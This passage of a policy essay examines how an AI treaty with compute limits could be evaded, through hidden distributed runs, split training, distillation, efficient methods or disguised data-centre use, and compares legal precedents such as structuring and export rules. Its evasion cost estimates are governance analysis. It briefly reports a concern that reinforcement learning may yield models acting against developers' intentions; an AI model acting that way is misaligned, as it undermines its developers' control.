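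The case that comes closest to enforcement happened outside the convention. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but became a party only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. That year the Security Council also sent in inspectors with sweeping powers. Iraq told them that it had done only a little defensive research, but suppliers' records showed that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq said they were for hospital tests, but its hospitals could have used only a small fraction of that amount, and much of it had come in drums far larger than a hospital would order. The inspectors were in effect applying the types-and-quantities test to supplies, because the germs themselves were gone. In July 1995, after four years of inspections, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. It admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with them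 only after the official who had overseen its weapons programmes defected that August.

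## Which kinds of evasion a purpose clause would be needed for

A carefully written limit on training compute already forbids much of what a developer might do to stay nominally below it. Because purpose is hard to prove, a purpose clause is worth adding only for evasion that a numerical limit can't cover.

We can test whether a kind of evasion requires a purpose clause by asking whether an inspector could say that the developer broke the limit without knowing what the developer wanted. The inspector is assumed to know everything about the developer's chips, training runs and contracts.

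- If the developer spread one run over many sites, yes. The total compute is above the limit wherever the chips are.
- If the developer divided one effort among companies, countries, periods or phases, or built on another model's outputs, it depends on what the treaty counts.
- If the training really was below the limit, but better methods made the model as capable as the ones the limit was supposed to prevent, no.
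- If the developer disguised the training as other work, usually yes, because a false label does not change the amount of compute.

### One run spread over many sites

A developer who needs 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP under a ban at 10^24 could do the whole run at once on chips in many small buildings, linked by the internet. The buildings would be hard to find, but a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP covers the run, because its compute is the total across all its chips. The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals also applies to a total.

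*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cost of hiding such a run. It takes its limit for an unregistered cluster, 16 H100-equivalents, from the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced that agreement. In his simulations, a developer who kept every cluster within the limit could reach 10^24 FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion.

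The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The $1.6 million estimate is for a run about twice that size (10^24 FLOP), and the $3.8 billion estimate is for one about two hundred times that size (10^26 FLOP). Rahman assumes that the developer can wait up to two years, has as much good training data as it wants and loses little to faulty machines. The prices cover hardware but not staff or electricity. Spreading a run also wastes compute, and by Rahman's adjustment for quality, the $3.8 billion model would be no better than one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. I think the estimate for 10^24 FLOP is fairly solid, but the one for 10^26 is much closer to a guess.

 

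Hiding a run also gets much more expensive as the run grows. The first tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost by about 19, and the second by more than 120, so concealment is cheapest at the low limits that a strict treaty would set. Concealment doesn't exploit a loophole, because a developer who hid a run of 10^25 FLOP from the European Commission would owe the same duties as one who trained in the open.

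The obvious numeric fix is to require registration of smaller clusters. Rahman also recommends a memory limit, under which owners would have to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. In the simulations, this limit forces the developer to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and adds roughly 50% to the cost of reaching 10^25. A developer with $46 million could still do it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that lower limits on cluster size also make tracking harder and more intrusive.

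A purpose clause would add little here, except perhaps for an unfinished run. If the developer plans to spread its 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP over two years, the run will not pass the ban's limit of 10^24 until the eighth month. Before then, inspectors could find every building without finding a breach. But a low declaration threshold solves this without any inquiry into aims. Scher and colleagues would require approval for anything above 10^22 FLOP, which this run would pass on its third day.

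### One effort divided into several runs

Whether the four data centres that trained one model in turn broke the limit of 10^24 FLOP depends on how compute is counted. If the count follows the weights, so that each run starts from the total compute already used to train the model, the second data centre broke the limit about a quarter of the way through its share.

This kind of cumulative counting is the best numeric fix for training that is split into separate runs, and it works regardless of who owns the data centres or how long they wait between runs. When the sites are in different countries, however, it doesn't settle who is responsible, because the first country trained a lawful model and exported it. A treaty could forbid governments to help one another exceed the limit, as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping anyone to do what it bans, but it would be unfair to blame the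 first country without asking whether it knew that the second would train the model past the limit.

Compute is harder to count in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the language model BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for much larger models, which is very uncertain, a developer could copy most of the capabilities of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the limit. The stronger model could be legal, since the regime that Barnett describes would let people keep running models that existed before the ban, and its outputs would then remain available.

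Drafters could count the compute behind the outputs. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, already includes synthetic data generation among the activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". But generating the data usually takes far less compute than training the model that generates it, and it is unclear when that earlier training should count:

- If it always counts, a university that asks a commercial chatbot to write a few thousand practice questions adds the chatbot's entire training compute to its own total, and breaks the treaty.
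- If it never counts, distillation is an easy way around the limit.
- If it counts above some share of the training data, evaders have a new number to stay below.

Pistillo and colleagues also mention that a developer could train several models below the limit and combine their outputs. Counting all the models in a product together toward the limit would catch this, but it would also catch an ordinary assistant that uses one model for speech and another for text.

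A purpose clause would be needed in these cases because the developer copying a forbidden model and the university writing practice questions may be using the same technique. The clause could be fairly narrow if the treaty tracks weights from one training run to the next, since it would only have to cover whether runs with no weights in common belong to one effort. The same question has come up for money and goods under existing laws against splitting.

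### Training that is really below the limit

Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch in one declared data centre, uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP and reports the figure honestly, but the model is as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP a few years earlier. No rule for counting compute can catch this, because the reported figure is correct.

How soon this could happen depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Researchers usually estimate the rate by choosing a level of capability and looking for models that reach it with less and less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a yearly improvement of two to six times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5 times from the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure that includes the effects of post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for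 AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a median estimate of about ten times, based on scattered data that the paper calls quite unreliable. Epoch AI's best guess is also ten times. The highest of these central estimates, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for matching a capability that another model has already reached.

The last column of the table shows how long each rate would take to bring a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP down to 10^24.

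| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (likely range 2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times (range 2 to 400) | 2 years (0.8 to 6.6) |
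| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

None of these numbers is very reliable. Epoch AI explains that companies often keep their training compute secret and that models soon max out the tests, so each trend line is based on only a few data points. There is also a serious argument that the figures would not apply under a treaty. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes in how developers build and train models account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, and both help large runs more than small ones. If so, developers confined to small runs would gain much less from new methods. However, the paper's experiments were tiny, and it extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, which could help small runs too.

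A treaty that also restricted research would slow improvement in methods further. Rahman, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, assumes that methods would then improve by 50% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take about eleven years rather than two, but arms control treaties are supposed to last longer.

Recent evidence suggests that the laws in force already have this problem. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,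 2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the totals include reinforcement learning. A reply there added that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

### Repairs for a limit that goes out of date

The simplest fix is to lower the limit as training methods improve. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a new law. Parties to a treaty would find this harder, judging by how long members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took to add novichoks to Schedule 1. Each reduction would also cover more harmless training.

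Drafters could instead start with a limit well below the level of training compute they consider dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues suggest such a safety buffer because improvements after training can be equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a 30-fold buffer lasts only about 18 months, even if nobody improves the model after training.

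Another idea is to define the limit in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and different calculations could give very different results. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would count as 4 × 10^24 if methods improve twofold a year, and as 3.6 × 10^27 if they improve sixtyfold a year.

A treaty could also limit a measure of the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. Lower is better. AI companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit does not go out of date merely because pre-training becomes cheaper. That matters, because OpenAI's loss has fallen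 about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated. (The data show loss over time and not the compute behind it, so they don't yield a rate for the table.)

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

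- Loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on a measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A developer could make the number look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- Companies would shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

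Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on the size of the first problem. It compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that capability rose about half as fast among models with the same pretraining loss as at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

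Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training. This measure comes closest to what governments care about, but it can't be taken until the model exists. Barnett argues that nobody can reliably verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so a ban that takes effect only after a test may come too late.

A purpose clause would be most useful here, because it could apply before training ends and would not restrict the university's protein model. But a clause against evading the compute limit would not be enough, since a developer who honestly uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP is not evading it. The clause would have to define the forbidden aim by what the model can do.

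A purpose clause would also miss accidents. A company that tries to build a better programming assistant and ends up with a system that can do AI research by itself did not aim at the forbidden capability. The chemical and biological weapons conventions ban keeping a weapon as well as making one, and a purpose clause could likewise cover a developer who discovers what the model can do and keeps training it. If the developer never finds out, only a lower limit or a capability test would help.

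### Training disguised as other work

A data centre's operator can report that its chips are answering customers' questions when they are in fact training a model. If the hidden training run is above the limit, it is illegal whatever the operator calls it, so a purpose clause adds nothing. A rule against false declarations is more useful, because an inspector can prove that the operator lied without finding out why.

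The best numeric fix is compute accounting, a term used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s at half their rated speed reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.3 days, so the operator of a site that large would have to account for more than 99% of the year.

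Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably recognise training from outside signs such as power consumption if a government was trying to fool them. They see more promise in limiting how much data can pass in and out of each group of chips. The limit would be high enough for answering questions in text but too low for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Like the register, this works only at sites the inspectors know about.

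Developers can also disguise the kind of model they are training, which matters if the limit depends on it. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite the objection that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and still escape the lower threshold if most of the data was something else. Diluting a Schedule 3 chemical to avoid a declaration works in much the same way. A numeric limit could fix this by counting only the biological data, although it may be hard to verify how much of it a developer used.

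Barnett suggests that a treaty should permit some training "aimed at narrow, safe domains", which would also tempt developers to disguise a general-purpose model as a narrow one, such as a protein model. A treaty with that exemption already depends on purpose, and it needs a version of the types-and-quantities test to prevent abuse. Inspectors can compare the training run with the specific purpose the developer has claimed. A protein model might well need 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but its developer would struggle to explain why most of the training data was computer code.

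## Existing laws against splitting and disguised purposes

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. This is a declaration threshold, so a customer may deposit a million dollars in cash as long as the bank files the report. Some customers split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid the report, and in 1986 Congress made that a crime, called structuring. The ban on structuring is probably the closest existing law to a ban on splitting a training run.

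### Splitting cash deposits

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". Treasury regulations add that the transactions can be of any size, at one or more banks, and on one or more days.

Banks must also add together all the cash they know one person has deposited on the same business day, so three deposits of $4,000 trigger a report whatever the customer intended. The structuring offence is meant for deposits the bank doesn't know about, such as those made at other banks.

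The offence depends on why someone split the money, not on what the money was for. A restaurant owner who divides up her honest takings to avoid the report is guilty. A drug dealer who deposits $50,000 at once and lets the bank report it is not guilty of this offence, although he may be guilty of money laundering. The general purpose criterion instead depends on what the chemical is for. A company may lawfully stay below a declaration threshold for phosgene if the gas is for making pesticides, but producing it for shells is illegal even if the company declares every tonne.

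Courts disagreed about how much the customer has to know. The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) settled the question in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988. The casino gave him a week to pay. When he came back with $100,000 in cash, the casino explained that it would have to report a cash payment of that size but not a cashier's cheque. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, and he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each.

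Prosecutors could easily show that Ratzlaf knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. The Supreme Court had to decide whether they also had to prove he knew that splitting the cash was illegal. Appeals courts had consistently held that they didn't need to prove this until one court disagreed in 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. The Supreme Court agreed with that court by five votes to four, because the penalty then applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that splitting up cash is not obviously wicked, since a shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week just to reduce the risk of a tax audit.

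Congress reversed the result eight months later by giving the offence its own penalty clause without that word. The current clause, in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, allows up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the customer knew of the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, but not that the customer knew splitting was illegal.

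Once the law became easier to enforce, tax officials used it against people who had done little wrong. In 2013 they took almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. She said she had kept her deposits small to save the bank paperwork, and the government eventually returned the money. Treasury inspectors reported in 2017 that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten sampled cases. Congress responded in 2019 by making purpose matter again, at least for seizures: the tax authorities can now seize structured money only if it came from crime or the owner was hiding some other offence.

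Convictions for structuring now seem to be rare. TRAC, a group that compiles federal enforcement records, counts four in part of the 2026 fiscal year (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). It usually classifies a case by its main charge, so the count may miss convictions where structuring was a secondary charge.

A similar offence would work against a developer who trains one model at four data centres in turn. It would depend on whether the developer had divided one effort to stay below the limit, not on whether the finished model was dangerous. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one effort. Ratzlaf had a single debt and had brought the cash to the casino, so the sum he divided was easy to identify. Four training runs that share weights are nearly as clear a case. A model trained on another model's outputs is much less clear, and the treaty would need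 to define when the two count as one effort.

The offence would not cover a developer who honestly uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP under a ban at 10^24, because that developer has divided nothing. A clause against "evading" the ban has to target division or concealment; otherwise it would punish developers who comply by staying below the threshold.

### Ordinary goods for a forbidden use

Under US export rules, the purpose that matters is usually the customer's. Exporters need a licence for listed sensitive goods, but they also need one for unlisted goods, such as an ordinary pump, if they know the buyer will use them to make chemical or biological weapons. Lawyers call this an end-use control. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids finding out.

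Under this standard, a subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty in 1998 to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, when it had reason to believe that the laboratory would use them in weapons research. The subsidiary paid a fine of $8.5 million. The laboratory's work on nuclear weapons made the likely use of the computers easier for prosecutors to show.

The first US controls on AI chips set numerical limits, and Nvidia designed chips to fit them. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that exceeded certain limits on both speed and data transfer rate. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which was as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the government changed the limits and began to require notification for some chips just below them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added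 to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In April 2025 the government simply told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. An end-use control would not have helped in the meantime, because Nvidia only wanted to sell as good a chip as the law allowed, which was not a forbidden purpose.

Officials have also used presumptions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a 2025 rule under which a factory exporting certain advanced chips must treat them as designed for data centres, and therefore restricted, unless it overcomes that presumption in one of three ways. Like the chemical convention's ban by default, the rule requires the party with the information to explain why the restriction should not apply.

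The nearest existing rule to a purpose clause for AI training dates from May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, announced that an exporter may need a licence for chips if it knows that a cloud company will use them to train certain AI models. The policy covers models trained for customers based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It sets no minimum amount of compute, so splitting the training would not avoid the rule. But the exporter is several steps removed from the customer's use of the model, and a general-purpose model can serve a military intelligence agency without having been trained for that purpose.

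### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

American officials decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia without one.

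The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely closes this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, whoever owns or runs it must then get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to comply.

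Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at half their rated speed, that many chips would take a month to reach 10^24 FLOP and ten months to reach 10^25. A customer just below the threshold could therefore do a lot of training without anyone needing a licence.

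The rule counters splitting by adding up the computing power that such customers receive across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. A cloud company with four connected sites therefore cannot count them separately. If a customer instead rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies and connects them itself, it is debatable whether the sites are linked, and each company might not know about the others.

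BIS calls this an end-use control, but it depends mainly on who the customer is. It covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to train a protein model, but not a Swiss company that rents the same chips with much worse intentions. Other controls may apply to the Swiss company if the exporter knows what it plans. Purpose matters chiefly through an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Customers could disguise other training as recommender work, so BIS will need something like the types-and-quantities test to check whether a shopping site needs the chips it rents.

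It is too early for an enforcement record on rented chips. The best-known prosecutions involving the chips themselves have been for smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors could prove that case by showing what the chips were and where they were going, without establishing what anyone would train on them.

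Enforcement of rules based on company ownership looks weaker. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, but in May Quartz (2026) described doubts about whether some had bought Nvidia chips without them. Some exporters may have misunderstood the law, because the government had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce a separate, broader set of chip controls. The bureau had to clarify in guidance that the older requirement still applied.

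### The EU's power to designate a model

The EU's AI Act can cover capable models below its compute threshold, regardless of anyone's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had both routes in September 2026, after that year's amendments.

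Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider the model's size, its training data, the compute used, the results of capability tests, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows that the Commission may rely on estimates of cost, time or energy to gauge compute. The Commission also considers how many people and businesses use the model, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Counting users helps with a popular product but not with a secret model.

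Designation covers efficient developers, at least on paper. If a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP is as capable as those above the threshold, the Commission can impose the same duties on its provider, and nobody has to show that the developer was evading the threshold or knew how capable the model was. The provider can ask for reassessment later, but the request needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, according to Article 52 as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

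The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. It has had little reason to, since the leading companies' best models are probably above 10^25 FLOP, and it could not enforce the rules on model providers until August. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before then. The first test of the new powers came in October over incidents at AI companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), rather than over a model below the threshold.

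Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. An authority that designates models by capability needs its own measurements, or it will depend on the companies it is supposed to judge.

### Counting rules in the EU, California and New York

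The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of training compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count compute used to generate synthetic data, as does the Act's preamble. Under the guidelines, providers should also estimate the total before a large run starts, rather than wait until it ends to find out whether they have exceeded the threshold.

The guidelines are less strict for a company that modifies someone else's model. It normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could use almost 10^25 FLOP to improve it without counting as a provider. The rule protects small businesses that fine-tune a model for their own customers, but it also creates another threshold that companies could evade by staying just below it.

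In California, SB 53's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has started training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This small purpose test within a numeric rule lets the definition cover unfinished runs. The definition is less clear about four separate companies that each supply a quarter of the compute, because it refers to the amount that a person has used or intends to use. A court would have to decide whether the other three companies' compute counts toward the last company's total.

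Under California's SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and no official can designate it as one. A state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

New York's RAISE Act is the most useful text on distillation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on such a model's outputs to have similar capabilities, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The developer's motive did not matter. A university that asked a chatbot for a few thousand practice questions would not have been covered, because it would have spent far less than $5 million and would not have produced a similar model.

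The clause still had gaps. At $2 an hour for an H100, a copy trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $1 million and fall outside it. A copy of a copy would also fall outside it, because the clause required the teacher model itself to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 clause therefore shows how a distillation rule can be written but offers less evidence of how one works in practice.

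### Punishing evasion, punishing end use and designating by capability

Suppose an AI treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP to prevent a certain dangerous capability. The table shows how a structuring offence, an end-use rule and a power of designation would each apply to the same five developers.

| Developer | Punishing evasion | Punishing end use | Designating by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
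| Divides one forbidden run among four data centres | Caught, if the limit was the reason | Caught, if the aim was the dangerous capability | Caught once the model shows the capability |
| Aims at the capability with an efficient run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP | Missed | Caught | Caught once the model shows the capability |
| Reaches the capability by accident below the limit | Missed | Missed until the developer finds out and carries on | Caught once someone tests the model |
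| Divides a harmless run to avoid the limit | Caught | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trains a harmless protein model below the limit | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Evasion is the easiest of the three to prove, because the limit is public and a series of runs that each stop just short of it needs an explanation. But the value of an evasion offence depends on the limit it enforces, which may be out of date. The offence also punishes people like Hinders whose underlying activity was harmless.

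An end-use rule is the closest to the general purpose criterion and can apply before the model exists. It also needs the most evidence, since the same chips and much of the same data can serve an innocent purpose. American export law makes this problem easier to handle by putting duties on suppliers, who can refuse a suspicious order and have less reason than the customer to hide its purpose. The November rule handles it largely through a test of where the customer is based, which wouldn't work in a treaty that is supposed to bind every party equally.

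Designation needs no evidence of intent, but it usually comes late. The EU can accept this delay because designation imposes duties that a provider can start to meet after the model exists. Under a ban, the authority would declare a finished model illegal, possibly after its weights had already been copied.

However, an official decision can make purpose easier to prove afterwards. Once the US government had told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, Nvidia could no longer export the chip without one and claim ignorance. Similarly, if an authority told a developer after the second data centre that it regarded all the runs as one effort, the developer would struggle to explain a third run as a misunderstanding.

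## Drafting a purpose clause for an AI agreement

A treaty that banned training AI "for hostile purposes" would miss nearly every developer that the compute limits are meant to stop. Someone who fills shells with phosgene intends to poison people, an aim that every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has agreed to condemn, but a company that trains a model with five times the permitted compute probably just wants a better product. Even the people most worried about superintelligence mostly expect its builders to lose control of it, not to use it as a weapon. The treaty's drafters therefore have to find some other purpose to forbid.

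### Three purposes a treaty could forbid

The treaty could forbid anyone to train a model to give it a named capability, such as doing AI research without human help. This comes closest to what governments fear. It applies before the model exists, does not restrict the university's protein model, and does not go out of date when training gets cheaper. It also avoids the need to predict what a model will be able to do, a problem that deterred Scher and colleagues from capability limits, because it depends on what the developer is trying to build. The developer usually knows that in advance, even if the attempt may fail.

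Developers of general-purpose models rarely aim at one capability. They train on a huge range of text and tasks to make the model better at nearly everything, and a dangerous ability may emerge along with the rest. A clause that covers only developers with a specific target will miss most of them, while one that covers anyone who wants a model to be as capable as possible will include almost everyone. Drafters can partly solve this by treating a result that the developer knows to be likely as part of the aim, much as US export rules treat an exporter's knowledge of a buyer's plans. Developers' public statements can also show their aim. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies say they want to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, though companies would presumably stop saying so once a treaty made such statements evidence against them.

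Alternatively, the treaty could forbid evasion of its own limits, as US law forbids splitting up cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements. Governments would already have agreed on the limits, so they would only need to agree to ban evasion, without settling which capabilities are dangerous or why. The clause would also target an aim that an ordinary commercial developer might actually have. But its value would depend on where the limits were set, because it would not cover very capable models that developers train below them without trying to evade them.

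A third option follows the Chemical Weapons Convention most closely. The AI agreement would ban training except for listed purposes, such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety research, and a developer's chips would have to suit its stated purpose. A government that suspected a violation would only have to show that no permitted purpose explains a data centre.

The types-and-quantities test could work fairly well on chips. If a company with 10,000 H100s says that it only answers customers' questions, inspectors can ask whether it has enough customers to keep them busy. The type of equipment matters too. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so a company that paid for fast links would have to explain why. (Very large models can need fast links even when they are only answering questions, so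 this would be a clue rather than proof.)

The list of permitted purposes is harder to get right. The Chemical Weapons Convention can permit "other peaceful purposes" because almost all non-peaceful uses of toxic chemicals involve poisoning people. An AI agreement with the same words would permit nearly everything it was meant to prevent, since selling a powerful assistant is a peaceful purpose. But if the agreement left those words out, every new use of AI training would be illegal until governments added it to the list. That could be slow, since the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months after the Salisbury attack to change one of its lists of chemicals.

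A purpose clause would probably work best if it mainly forbade pursuing a named capability and made evasion a separate charge that is easier to prove. The closed list is more useful for inspectors questioning a large site than for defining what is legal.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most developed draft that combines a general ban with numeric limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. Both have the same general ban and main compute limits, but many of the provisions for implementing them differ.

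| | Annotated treaty | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members, who mostly decide by majority | The United States and China at first, who decide by consensus |
| Approval of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
| Training methods above 10^22 FLOP | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
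| Chip clusters that owners must register | More computing capacity than 16 H100s | More computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s |
| Restricted research on training methods | Any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier models | Significant advances toward superintelligence, or dramatic cuts in the compute needed |
| Restricted research on evasion | All distributed training methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Distributed methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits |

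The annotated treaty's drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. Readers should therefore not make too much of a loose phrase, although a real treaty would still have to close the gaps left by such wording.

#### "By any means"

Article I commits each party not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means". The word "seek" makes this a purpose clause. A government that tries to develop or deploy superintelligence breaks it, even if the attempt fails and however little compute it uses.

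The weakness is Article II's definition of superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Few developers would describe their goal that way, and nobody could safely test whether a system meets the definition. A company that wants a model able to do AI research by itself could honestly deny seeking superintelligence in this sense, although Scher and colleagues want their agreement to stop AI development before that point.

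Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] as described in this Agreement". The drafters wanted to prevent accidents as well as deliberate attempts. They contrast their text with an international protocol on blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but does not stop anyone from making one by accident. However, the words "as described in this Agreement" probably refer to the detailed rules in the later articles. If so, this part of Article I forbids nothing beyond what those rules already forbid.

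#### The free zone below 10^22 FLOP

Under Article IV, anyone "may conduct" training runs below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval". The draft leaves it unclear whether Article I still applies to such runs. A developer accused over a small run would argue that "may conduct" is a permission, and that a specific permission normally prevails over a general ban.

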